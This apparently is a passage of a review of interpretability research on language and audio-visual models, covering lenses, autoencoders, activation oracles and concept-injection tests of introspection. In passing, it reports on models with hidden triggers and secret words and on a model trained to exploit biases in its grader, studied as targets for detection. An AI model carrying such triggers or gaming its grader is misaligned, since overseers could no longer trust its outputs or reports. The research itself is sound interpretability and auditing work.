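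The researchers then used the logit lens at the position where the language model gives its answer to compare the scores of words such as "question" and "statement". They summarized the result as the probability that a randomly chosen question would score higher for "question" than a randomly chosen statement would, where guessing gives 0.5. They calculated a similar figure for the emotions. The best layer scored between 0.81 and 1.00 in eight of the eleven combinations of model and recordings where the model had not trained on the recordings.

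To measure how much the sound affected the answers, Peng and Nuchged gave each model the written transcript, then the transcript with a note such as "(asking a question)", and finally the recording. They compared how often the model identified the right category in each case:

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript).

A recovery of 0% means that hearing the speech helped no more than reading it, and 100% means that it helped as much as being given the answer in writing. These are the results, in per cent:

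| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D recordings | Emotion, VESUS recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36 | 48 | 24 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30 | 92 | 43 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0 | not tested | 59 |

DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" to every recording, even though a linear probe could perfectly separate its activations for questions and statements. In the other three models, a probe extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 of the 1 bit needed to tell questions from statements, with wide margins of error. Their poor use of intonation may therefore be partly due to a weak signal.

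The researchers then used concept injection at the answer position, in the layer where the logit lens worked best. Their concept vector was the average activation for one category minus the average for the other. Adding it moved the scores of the answer words in the expected direction in all eighteen combinations tested. On the CREMA-D recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni recognized 36.6% of angry voices when choosing between "angry" and "neutral". When the researchers added twice the vector, an edit about 37% as long as a typical activation, the model recognized all of them.

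The researchers also copied in activations from real recordings. Replacing the activation for a sad recording with one for a happy recording of the same words moved the scores towards "happy", and the reverse swap moved them towards "sad". The same swap in layer 1 had almost no effect.

These edits do not restore the model's ability to distinguish the recordings. At high enough strength, the edit for "angry" also makes the model label neutral voices angry. This edit changes activations at layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni, where they already largely determine the answer, so adding the average difference between angry and neutral recordings may act much like raising the score of the word "angry". A better test would strengthen whatever signal each recording already produces, without choosing the category in advance. Zhaoning Zhang's edit to the squiggle activations worked this way and had no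 effect.

Peng and Nuchged have some evidence that their edits involve the sound. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Between 33 and 102 features accounted for 95% of the measured influence on the answer scores, and pushing only those features raised recognition of the chosen category to at least 99% in 17 of 18 combinations. On the CREMA-D emotion recordings, some of the most influential features in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio-Flamingo-3 correlated with loudness at 0.51 to 0.73, even though the researchers had selected the features without using any measurements of the sound. For questions, the features correlated only weakly with the slope of the pitch, at about 0.3.

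### Highlighting regions the model attends to

Changing the picture can also help a model use what it contains. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. used pictures in which people had marked the region needed to answer each question. Deeper layers attended more to these regions than to the rest of the picture, even when the model answered wrongly. The researchers used this attention to highlight the regions:

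1. Using about 100 marked examples, they found the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions.
2. For a new question, they averaged those layers' attention to each part of the picture.
3. They removed isolated peaks and smoothed the result into a map, e, with high values where attention was strong.
4. They multiplied each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5e, which darkens the areas the model attended to least, and asked the question again with the new picture.

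Eight models answered questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. The intervention raised the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one by 5.7 percentage points on average. Instructing the models to attend to the evidence changed that share by less than a point in either direction, so a reminder alone was not enough.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. For technical reasons, the researchers highlighted its pictures, and those for the other LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, using attention from Qwen2.5-VL, so its gain is not good evidence that a model can benefit from its own attention. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

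Even these gains don't show that the models had already encoded the right text. A model can attend to the right part of an image and still misread the letters there. Darkening the surroundings also changes what the encoder computes, so it might make the representation of the text clearer as well as help the language model use it.

### Learned habits and missing information

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models' reliance on habit by asking them to count things in pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one edited to contradict what is usual, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 original pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. In about half the cases where it gave the familiar number for an edited picture, a probe on an earlier layer had assigned the true number a probability above 50%.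 Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number.

Zhou and colleagues also copied the activation at the end of the prompt from the run on the edited picture into the run on the original. This barely affected the scores of the two numbers until late in the model, and most of the jump came from attention in layer 27 of 36. Training on such pairs raised accuracy on one set of questions from 11.6% to 65.2%. Some of that gain might come from learning to avoid the familiar number, but the probe results suggest that the model often had the true count available.

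Matching points in photographs also looks like a problem of learning. Zhaoning Zhang's training changed only the language model's attention, so the encoder must already have supplied the detail that the trained model used. Training on just 500 examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 23.9 points. The squiggle results also suggest a problem of learning, although names cannot be the whole explanation, since models learned to match new shapes without them. DeSTA2.5-Audio always answers "statement" even though its activations clearly separate the two kinds of sentence, so this answer is a habit too.

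Phi-4-multimodal's trouble with emotion looks more like missing information. On the VESUS recordings, a probe on its projector's output identified the emotion only 42% of the time, no better than with a random encoder. A linear probe can miss information, but the language model probably receives much less information about emotion than those in the other three models. Qwen2.5-Omni falls in between on the same recordings. A probe on its projector's output identified the emotion 71% of the time, but the logit lens score in its language model was only 0.63. The language model receives the information but seems not to turn it into anything close to an answer.

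## Translating activations into words

In the experiments on tone, blocks and squiggles, researchers decided in advance which property to look for. Other tools turn any activation into words, so they can reveal details that nobody thought to test for. They also give some idea of how much of an activation can be put into words. Their developers have tested them mainly on text, so they provide only indirect evidence about pictures and sound.

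### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats an earlier layer as if it encoded information in the same way as the last one, so its readouts become less reliable the earlier the layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which they tested mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The method has three steps:

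1. The researchers run the model on 1,000 passages of text. For each activation at layer ℓ, they calculate how a slight change in it would affect the final activations at the same position, t, and at every later position, t′.
2. They average these tables over all positions and passages to get one matrix for the layer:

   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual scoring step:

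   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here E is the average, norm rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

In a single passage, a change to an activation might make "blue" more likely only because the sentence happens to need a colour. Averaging over many passages removes most of these coincidental effects, so the highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce at some point, even if not immediately.

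For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as intended for 70% of 50 such prompts, so the model often uses what the lens finds.

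### The J-space and its capacity

The lens gives each token its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all the activations that can be built by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. To find the part of an activation h that lies in the J-space, they look for the closest match of this kind:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + r,

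where each v is a token's direction, each a is its strength and r is whatever remains. The limit on k is essential. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so with no limit the directions could reproduce almost any activation, whether or not it had much to do with the words.

The J-space part explains at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. To estimate capacity, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding directions until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25 directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the capacity as "a few dozen concepts".

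That figure is probably too high if a concept means a separate idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the lens's top 25 words at any one point, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two were in a single layer's top 25. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list of 80 soon appeared, including animals the model had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the category through many of its members, so 25 active directions can correspond to far fewer than 25 ideas.

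Variance is also a poor measure of how much information words can capture, because it gives large differences more weight than small ones. A tiny difference in an activation can identify an exact shade, while a large one may indicate only that the text is in English. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that words leave out 90% of the information.

The J-space matters much more for what the model can report than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors without using the lens and split each into a J-space part, which held 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then swapped one concept for another. Swapping only the J-space parts brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainders. The remainders'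 effect disappeared when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

### Line length and other routine information

When a language model continues text that has a fixed line width, it has to keep track of how long each line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 such passages with three different tasks. They also swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. These are the results for one passage:

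| Task | Number words among the lens's top three | Response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break in about the right place | Unchanged |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other ten passages gave similar results. When the model is only continuing the text, its activations encode the line length, which affects where it breaks the line, but the length is not in the J-space. It enters the J-space when the model has to state the length or work something out from it. The model can therefore use a detail that is not in a reportable form, and a question can bring the detail into that form.

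The number words are only roughly accurate. For a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to count silently, the top-ranked number was correct only 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how they phrased the request. In the table, the swap should have turned 46 into 66, but the model answered 65. The lens does not show whether the model's own count is equally imprecise or whether it loses precision when the model puts it into words.

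A word can also be in the J-space without affecting how the model does the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model identify the language as French, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

Instructions can change which words the lens ranks highly without changing the underlying representation. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. This moved "python" up the lens's ranking but barely affected a probe that detected Python code from the rest of the activation. Sentences actually written in the past tense had the opposite effect: they strongly affected a probe for tense, while "past" remained far down the ranking. A model asked to imagine a blue wall as green might have "green" in its J-space while the rest of its activations still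 represented blue.

### Details without a single-token name

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so for a prompt that required the model to think of photosynthesis, the lens could at best show the fragment "phot". Like the logit lens, it can also miss a shade between two colour words. The strengths of several words could in principle indicate such a shade, but researchers usually read only the ranked list.

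The list also doesn't show which words belong together. If "pale", "dark", "left" and "right" all appear while a model processes an image of two socks, the reader can't tell which sock is paler. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise its concepts in ways the lens misses.

The *template lens* is one of two methods tried for reading expressions longer than one token. Claude wrote passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word itself. For each word, the method averages the model's activations at the ends of its passages, subtracts the average for the other words, and rescales the result. This gives a direction for every word, however many tokens it has. The lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes showed the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate step that led to it.

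The *oracle lens* uses a model trained to propose short phrases whose directions add up to the activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling to give every direction in activation space equal weight. This figure can't be compared directly with the J-space's 10%, because the rescaling changes what counts as a large difference.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have a privileged role because a language model can only produce tokens. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its J-space. That part could represent a shade or texture that has no name, and a lens based on vocabulary would miss it.

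### Dehaene and Naccache's interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the *global workspace* in a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a limited workspace that makes it available to many other processes. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they regard the J-space as a close parallel because its contents are limited, reportable and available for many tasks, while routine processing takes place elsewhere. The line-length experiment impressed them because the same information became accessible on demand.

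Dehaene and Naccache also see important differences. The brain's workspace depends on activity that loops back through the same circuits, whereas information passes through a language model's layers only once for each token. Claude also lacks a body and lasting memories of its conversations. They thought 25 concepts was too many, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four, but suspected that several words might describe one idea. The later experiment with lists supported them.

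Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation concerned *ignition*. When a stimulus becomes strong enough for a person to notice it, brain activity jumps instead of growing in proportion to the stimulus. They proposed showing a model an image at different contrasts. If the J-space works like the brain's workspace, its representation of the image should switch on abruptly at some contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At that contrast, repeated trials should produce either a strong response or almost none.

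Gurnee and colleagues then ran a related test with words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the vectors for two countries:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

where e_A and e_B are the two vectors and α runs from 0 to 1. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The rest of the activation showed the same switch, only slightly later and less sharply, so the effect is not unique to the J-space.

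The result may not extend to shades of colour. It makes sense for the model to settle on either France or China because no country is halfway between them, but there are real shades between navy and black. The test also measures which of two things the model represents, whereas the contrast test measures whether it represents a faint one at all. An image test could vary shade and contrast separately. If the J-space jumped from one colour name to the next while earlier layers changed smoothly, fine detail would be lost in the conversion to a reportable form.

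### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The lenses read an activation as a list of words or short phrases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained one model to describe an activation in several short paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the second keeps only the layers up to the one being read. Training has two stages:

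1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many passages, describing what a language model might be representing at the end of each. The first model learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the second learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. The first model then writes its own descriptions, z, of new activations. It gets a higher reward the more accurately the second model rebuilds the activation from the description, while the second model keeps learning to rebuild more accurately.

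If R(z) is the rebuilt activation, the average error is

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

and the fraction of variance recovered is

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The first stage reached about 0.3 to 0.4. After the second, the scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8, so descriptions of a few hundred words were enough to recover most of the variance.

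The remaining 20% to 40% isn't a direct measure of what the words leave out. The second model may fail to use information in the description. It may also fill in missing details from what usually occurs together, as an image decoder might colour every lawn green. The two models could also develop a private code, for example by giving meaning to paragraph order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

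A description can also score high while losing fine detail. If the differences among shades of blue make up 1% of the variance, describing every shade as "blue" lowers the score by at most 0.01. Results on other tests also suggest that the score is a rough guide. The descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 recovered less variance than those for two smaller models, yet they did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. On one of these tests, classification, the second stage of training raised accuracy only from 83% to 86%.

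### False details in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about names, quotations or other specifics. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout the second stage of training, even as the reconstructions improved.

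This is a serious problem for anyone looking for fine perceptual detail. If a description gives a wall's colour as "slate blue with a hint of green", the "blue" is more trustworthy than the rest. The researchers found that true statements recur more often than false ones in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting them usually harms the reconstruction more. Neither sign is reliable enough to show whether a particular statement is true.

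Researchers can edit a description to test whether the model uses the information in it. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's real activation. When they added this difference at sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house", although only about half the attempts succeeded. The same method could test whether a model uses the shade named in a description, by changing "navy" to "royal blue" and checking whether the model now matches the color patch with a different sample.

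These tools may be unable to describe some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour. Other methods might find the trigger in the model's activations even if the model can't put it into words. The published tests concern text, so whether fine shades are like this is an open question.

### Asking questions about an activation

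A general description may simply not mention the detail a researcher cares about. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The researchers insert an activation v into the oracle after its second layer by adding it to the activation h of a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Researchers then ask a question in ordinary language, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activation.

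The oracles could also find information that was absent from the text. In one test on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. It was about 97% accurate at identifying whether a model had learned to treat its user as male or female. But guessing would be right half the time on the male-or-female question and almost never on the secret word, so the two scores don't show how much accuracy falls as the detail becomes finer.

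Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 percentage points. An oracle asked whether the left sock is paler could guess "yes". A fair test would use the same question with activations from many pairs of socks, including identical pairs and pairs in which the right sock is paler.

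Oracles and natural language autoencoders both rescale each activation to a standard size before reading it, which keeps its direction but discards its original size. If a model recorded brightness partly in the size of its activations, these tools would miss that part. The loss may be small, because language models usually also rescale activations before each layer reads them.

### Sparse autoencoders

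Sparse autoencoders, which Peng and Nuchged used to study prosody, also rebuild activations, but from a fixed dictionary of directions, called features, instead of sentences. Their basic form is

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

The first equation computes a strength for each feature, using ReLU to replace negative values with zero. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up the features, each multiplied by its strength. Training chooses the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d to make ĥ close to h while keeping most strengths at zero. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, then label the feature.

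Karvonen and colleagues tried using such features to train their oracles. For Qwen3-8B, they made three dictionaries of 65,000 features each, with about 80 active for a typical token. They kept about 45,000 features whose automatically written labels scored well and trained the oracle to answer yes-or-no questions about them. For a feature that responds to sports stadiums, they might ask whether it was related to stadiums and, separately, whether it was related to libraries. In another task, they took 60,000 features from each dictionary and trained the oracle to produce the five texts that activated each most strongly.

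The oracle became much better at describing features, but it still didn't outperform a baseline using GPT-5 mini. It improved modestly on some classification tasks, but barely improved on the tests of hidden information and sometimes did slightly worse. The researchers left these examples out of the final training data. Questions that contrast stadiums with libraries give an oracle little practice at fine distinctions, so this experiment doesn't show how well it could learn to tell similar features apart.

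### How dictionary size affects grain

The features depend on the size of the dictionary researchers choose. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several more specific ones. A small dictionary for a simple language model had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one that responded mainly to the letters, another mainly to the digits, and a third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of about a million features became eleven in a dictionary of 34 million.

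The studied model was the same for each dictionary size, so its representations had not become finer. The larger dictionary can have separate features for frequent combinations, which lets it rebuild activations more accurately without using more features at a time. The base64 example shows that these divisions can reflect real differences in the activations, including some the researchers had not expected.

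For a continuous property such as hue, the divisions can be arbitrary. Suppose a model arranges hues evenly around a circle and a dictionary can use only one feature for each hue. With 8 evenly spaced features, the best reconstruction misses about 5% of the squared length of an activation on average. With 80 features, it misses about 0.05%. The model seems to have 8 colour categories under the first dictionary and 80 under the second, but it represents a continuous range in both cases.

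Splitting can also remove the general feature. A large dictionary might have features for navy, sky blue and turquoise but none that responds to every blue. The model could still represent blue in general. Finding a "blue" feature in a smaller dictionary also would not establish that the model has a separate label for the category.

Training data matters as well as size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no clear feature for the broader idea of biased grading. The natural language autoencoder did describe that idea, although its training text didn't mention it either. It had started as a copy of the model under study, which had learned about the biases.

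Even a single "blue" feature can distinguish two shades if one consistently activates it more strongly than the other, so the number of features is a poor measure of how finely a model represents colour. The strengths of the features are more informative. Researchers could keep the dictionary fixed, show the model many images of each shade, and calculate d′ from the strengths.

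## Injection experiments: whether a model can name, grade and locate a change in its own state

Concept injection tests whether a model can report on its own activations, which researchers can also read from outside with lenses and sparse autoencoders. The experiments test increasingly precise reports, from saying only that something changed to naming the change and giving its strength and position.

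### Lindsey's experiment and criteria

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test Claude models released in 2024 and 2025. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Lindsey recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about dust" for 50 random words. Subtracting the average for other words gave each word a concept vector.
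2. A prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials.
3. Lindsey added one of the vectors at a single layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, Lindsey added nothing.
4. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, the released models never reported an injection.

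The model therefore failed to report most injections correctly. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones dominated its answer. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model claimed to see a speck of dust. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. *Accuracy* requires the description to be true. *Grounding* requires it to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a neural network only because it learned to do so in training, the description is accurate but not grounded. *Internality* requires that the state not influence the description by way of the model's own output. A model fails this criterion if it notices that it is writing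 about dust and infers from this that it is thinking about dust. *Metacognitive representation* requires the model to represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely to turn the state into words.

The experiment tests the first three criteria fairly directly. The injection changes the model's state but not the text, and the grading rule excludes answers that mention the concept before claiming to detect a thought. The evidence for the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is indirect. It relies on the argument, illustrated by the "love" example, that pushing a model towards one word does not by itself make it claim to detect a thought. Lindsey does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation itself.

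### Detecting that something changed

The main objection is that an injection may simply make a model more likely to say "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected a thought injected at a particular sentence. After they corrected for the model's general preference for "no", it seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer 97% of the time. But the same injections raised the score of "yes" by almost exactly as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection in this model was a bias towards "yes".

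Lindsey had run the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no bias towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked simple factual questions and found little bias in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. But when they asked questions closer to the original one, the injected model was, at many layers, as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of the layers where this did not happen, Qwen still agreed in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than it agreed with either claim, so a bias towards "yes" explains some of the detections at that layer but not all of them.

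In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange. They removed it before asking about the injection, so the model had to rely on what remained in its stored activations. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Answers to plain factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. But answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than answers about the injection. These results count against the idea that injections make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but they may still have that effect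 when the model is unsure.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection inside Gemma-3-27B. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to it, each to changes in particular directions. Together they suppress later "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". When the researchers set the gate features back to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested whether detection depended on a single "yes" direction. They took pairs of concepts the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference and its opposite separately. If only one direction mattered, the model should detect at most one of the two, but it detected both for 23% of pairs.

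The same experiments suggest that models could report more injections than they do. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Before the training that follows initial learning from text, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some.

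Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in the usual design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they injected nothing but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

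Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on something that can't be inferred from the input, which injection guarantees, and it must come from a representation *of* the model's own state. A rule that prints a warning whenever an activation is unusually large, their example, meets only the first condition. This is a good reason not to infer self-monitoring from detection rates. But the three-answer test mainly measures whether a model knows the cause of a change. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a model could register a real change in its activations and be wrong about its cause.

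Smaller models often report nothing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, as they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then compared their reports of a change with those from sham trials. Real interventions scored higher than sham ones with a probability of 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet linear probes detected the interventions with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the interventions' strength, and a model trained to report them got all 200 test trials right. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but it stated somewhat lower confidence in that answer after a real intervention.

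*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar result for an injected pain state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name it. Without training, reports were more frequent than in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. In both studies the change was present in the activations and could become reportable, but the models did not report it by default.

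### Naming the concept

Correctly naming an injected concept is weak evidence of introspection on its own, because the injection itself makes the model more likely to produce that word. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the researchers wrote the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, so the model could name the concept without having to detect anything. The injected word was the top prediction in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron.

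Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts and found that models detect an injection much more often than they correctly name the injected concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers but named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%.

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should often be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. In their account, either the injection then pushes the model to the right word or the model falls back on a default.

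Two further experiments separate naming from detection. In one, the researchers made the model appear to have replied to the instructions with the concept word, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4, and caused no false alarms. In the other, they stopped the injection before the answer began, and correct naming dropped sharply. This suggests that correct naming had depended largely on the injection continuing to push the model towards the word.

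Gemma-3-27B shows the same separation between detection and naming. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, whereas naming improved towards the last layers. Resetting the gate features to normal cut detection by about three quarters, but when the researchers supplied the claim of detection, it lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

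There is some evidence that models retain more about the concept than their wrong guesses suggest. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the answer was a number, a push towards the word "death" would not by itself favour the right one. Under the best of 24 prompts, the predictions carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about the concept, about as much as narrowing nine options to three. But the researchers read these predictions from a late layer with the logit lens, not from the model's answers. The model almost always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread". The researchers accept that the result could also mean only that the injected state persists, not that the model recognizes it as its own.

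### Comparing two strengths

To test whether a model can grade a change, Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. Neither a bias towards "yes" nor a preference for the first or second sentence can help the model on this test.

For injections at layer 3, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and less often when they were 3 and 5, so its judgement was graded. Accuracy didn't depend only on the size of the difference, since it fell to 73% for strengths 2 and 6, which are as far apart as 3 and 7. For injections from layer 15 onwards, the model did no better than guessing.

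Hahami and colleagues attribute this limit to how information moves through the network. Attention heads detect an injection almost immediately, but the network needs many more layers to turn that signal into an answer. Meanwhile, the altered activations drift back towards what they would have been without the injection. An injection in a late layer leaves too few layers to complete the answer.

This explanation fits their measurements, but early injections are also the hardest to distinguish from changes in the text. At layer 0, the injection alters the vectors for the words almost as soon as they enter the model, so a strong injection may have the same effect as making the sentence stranger. The test would be stronger if it included sentences made strange to different degrees by ordinary edits.

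Models give less specific reports when asked for a number instead of a comparison. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their own states numerically, and injecting emotional directions changed the ratings as expected. But a rating often followed a probe for another concept more closely than a probe for the state being rated. A model that rates its calmness 7 out of 10 may therefore be reporting something real about its activations, but not necessarily calmness.

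Grading the strength of an injection also tests only one kind of detail. To tell a strong injection of "dust" from a weak one, a model must detect how much of the concept is present, but telling two blues apart requires it to detect small differences in content. None of these comparisons varied the content while keeping the strength fixed.

### Locating the change

To test whether a model can locate an injection, Hahami and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read ten sentences and say which one contained the injection. Its best accuracy was 88%, compared with 10% for guessing, again only for injections in early layers. Each set of trials used the same ten sentences and moved the injection from one to another, so the model could not identify the right sentence from its wording.

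Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used single tokens instead of sentences and allowed the model to answer "none". They added a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and took the model's highest-scoring label as its answer. They repeated this with digits, letters and words as labels, in order and shuffled. These are the average scores, in per cent:

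| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

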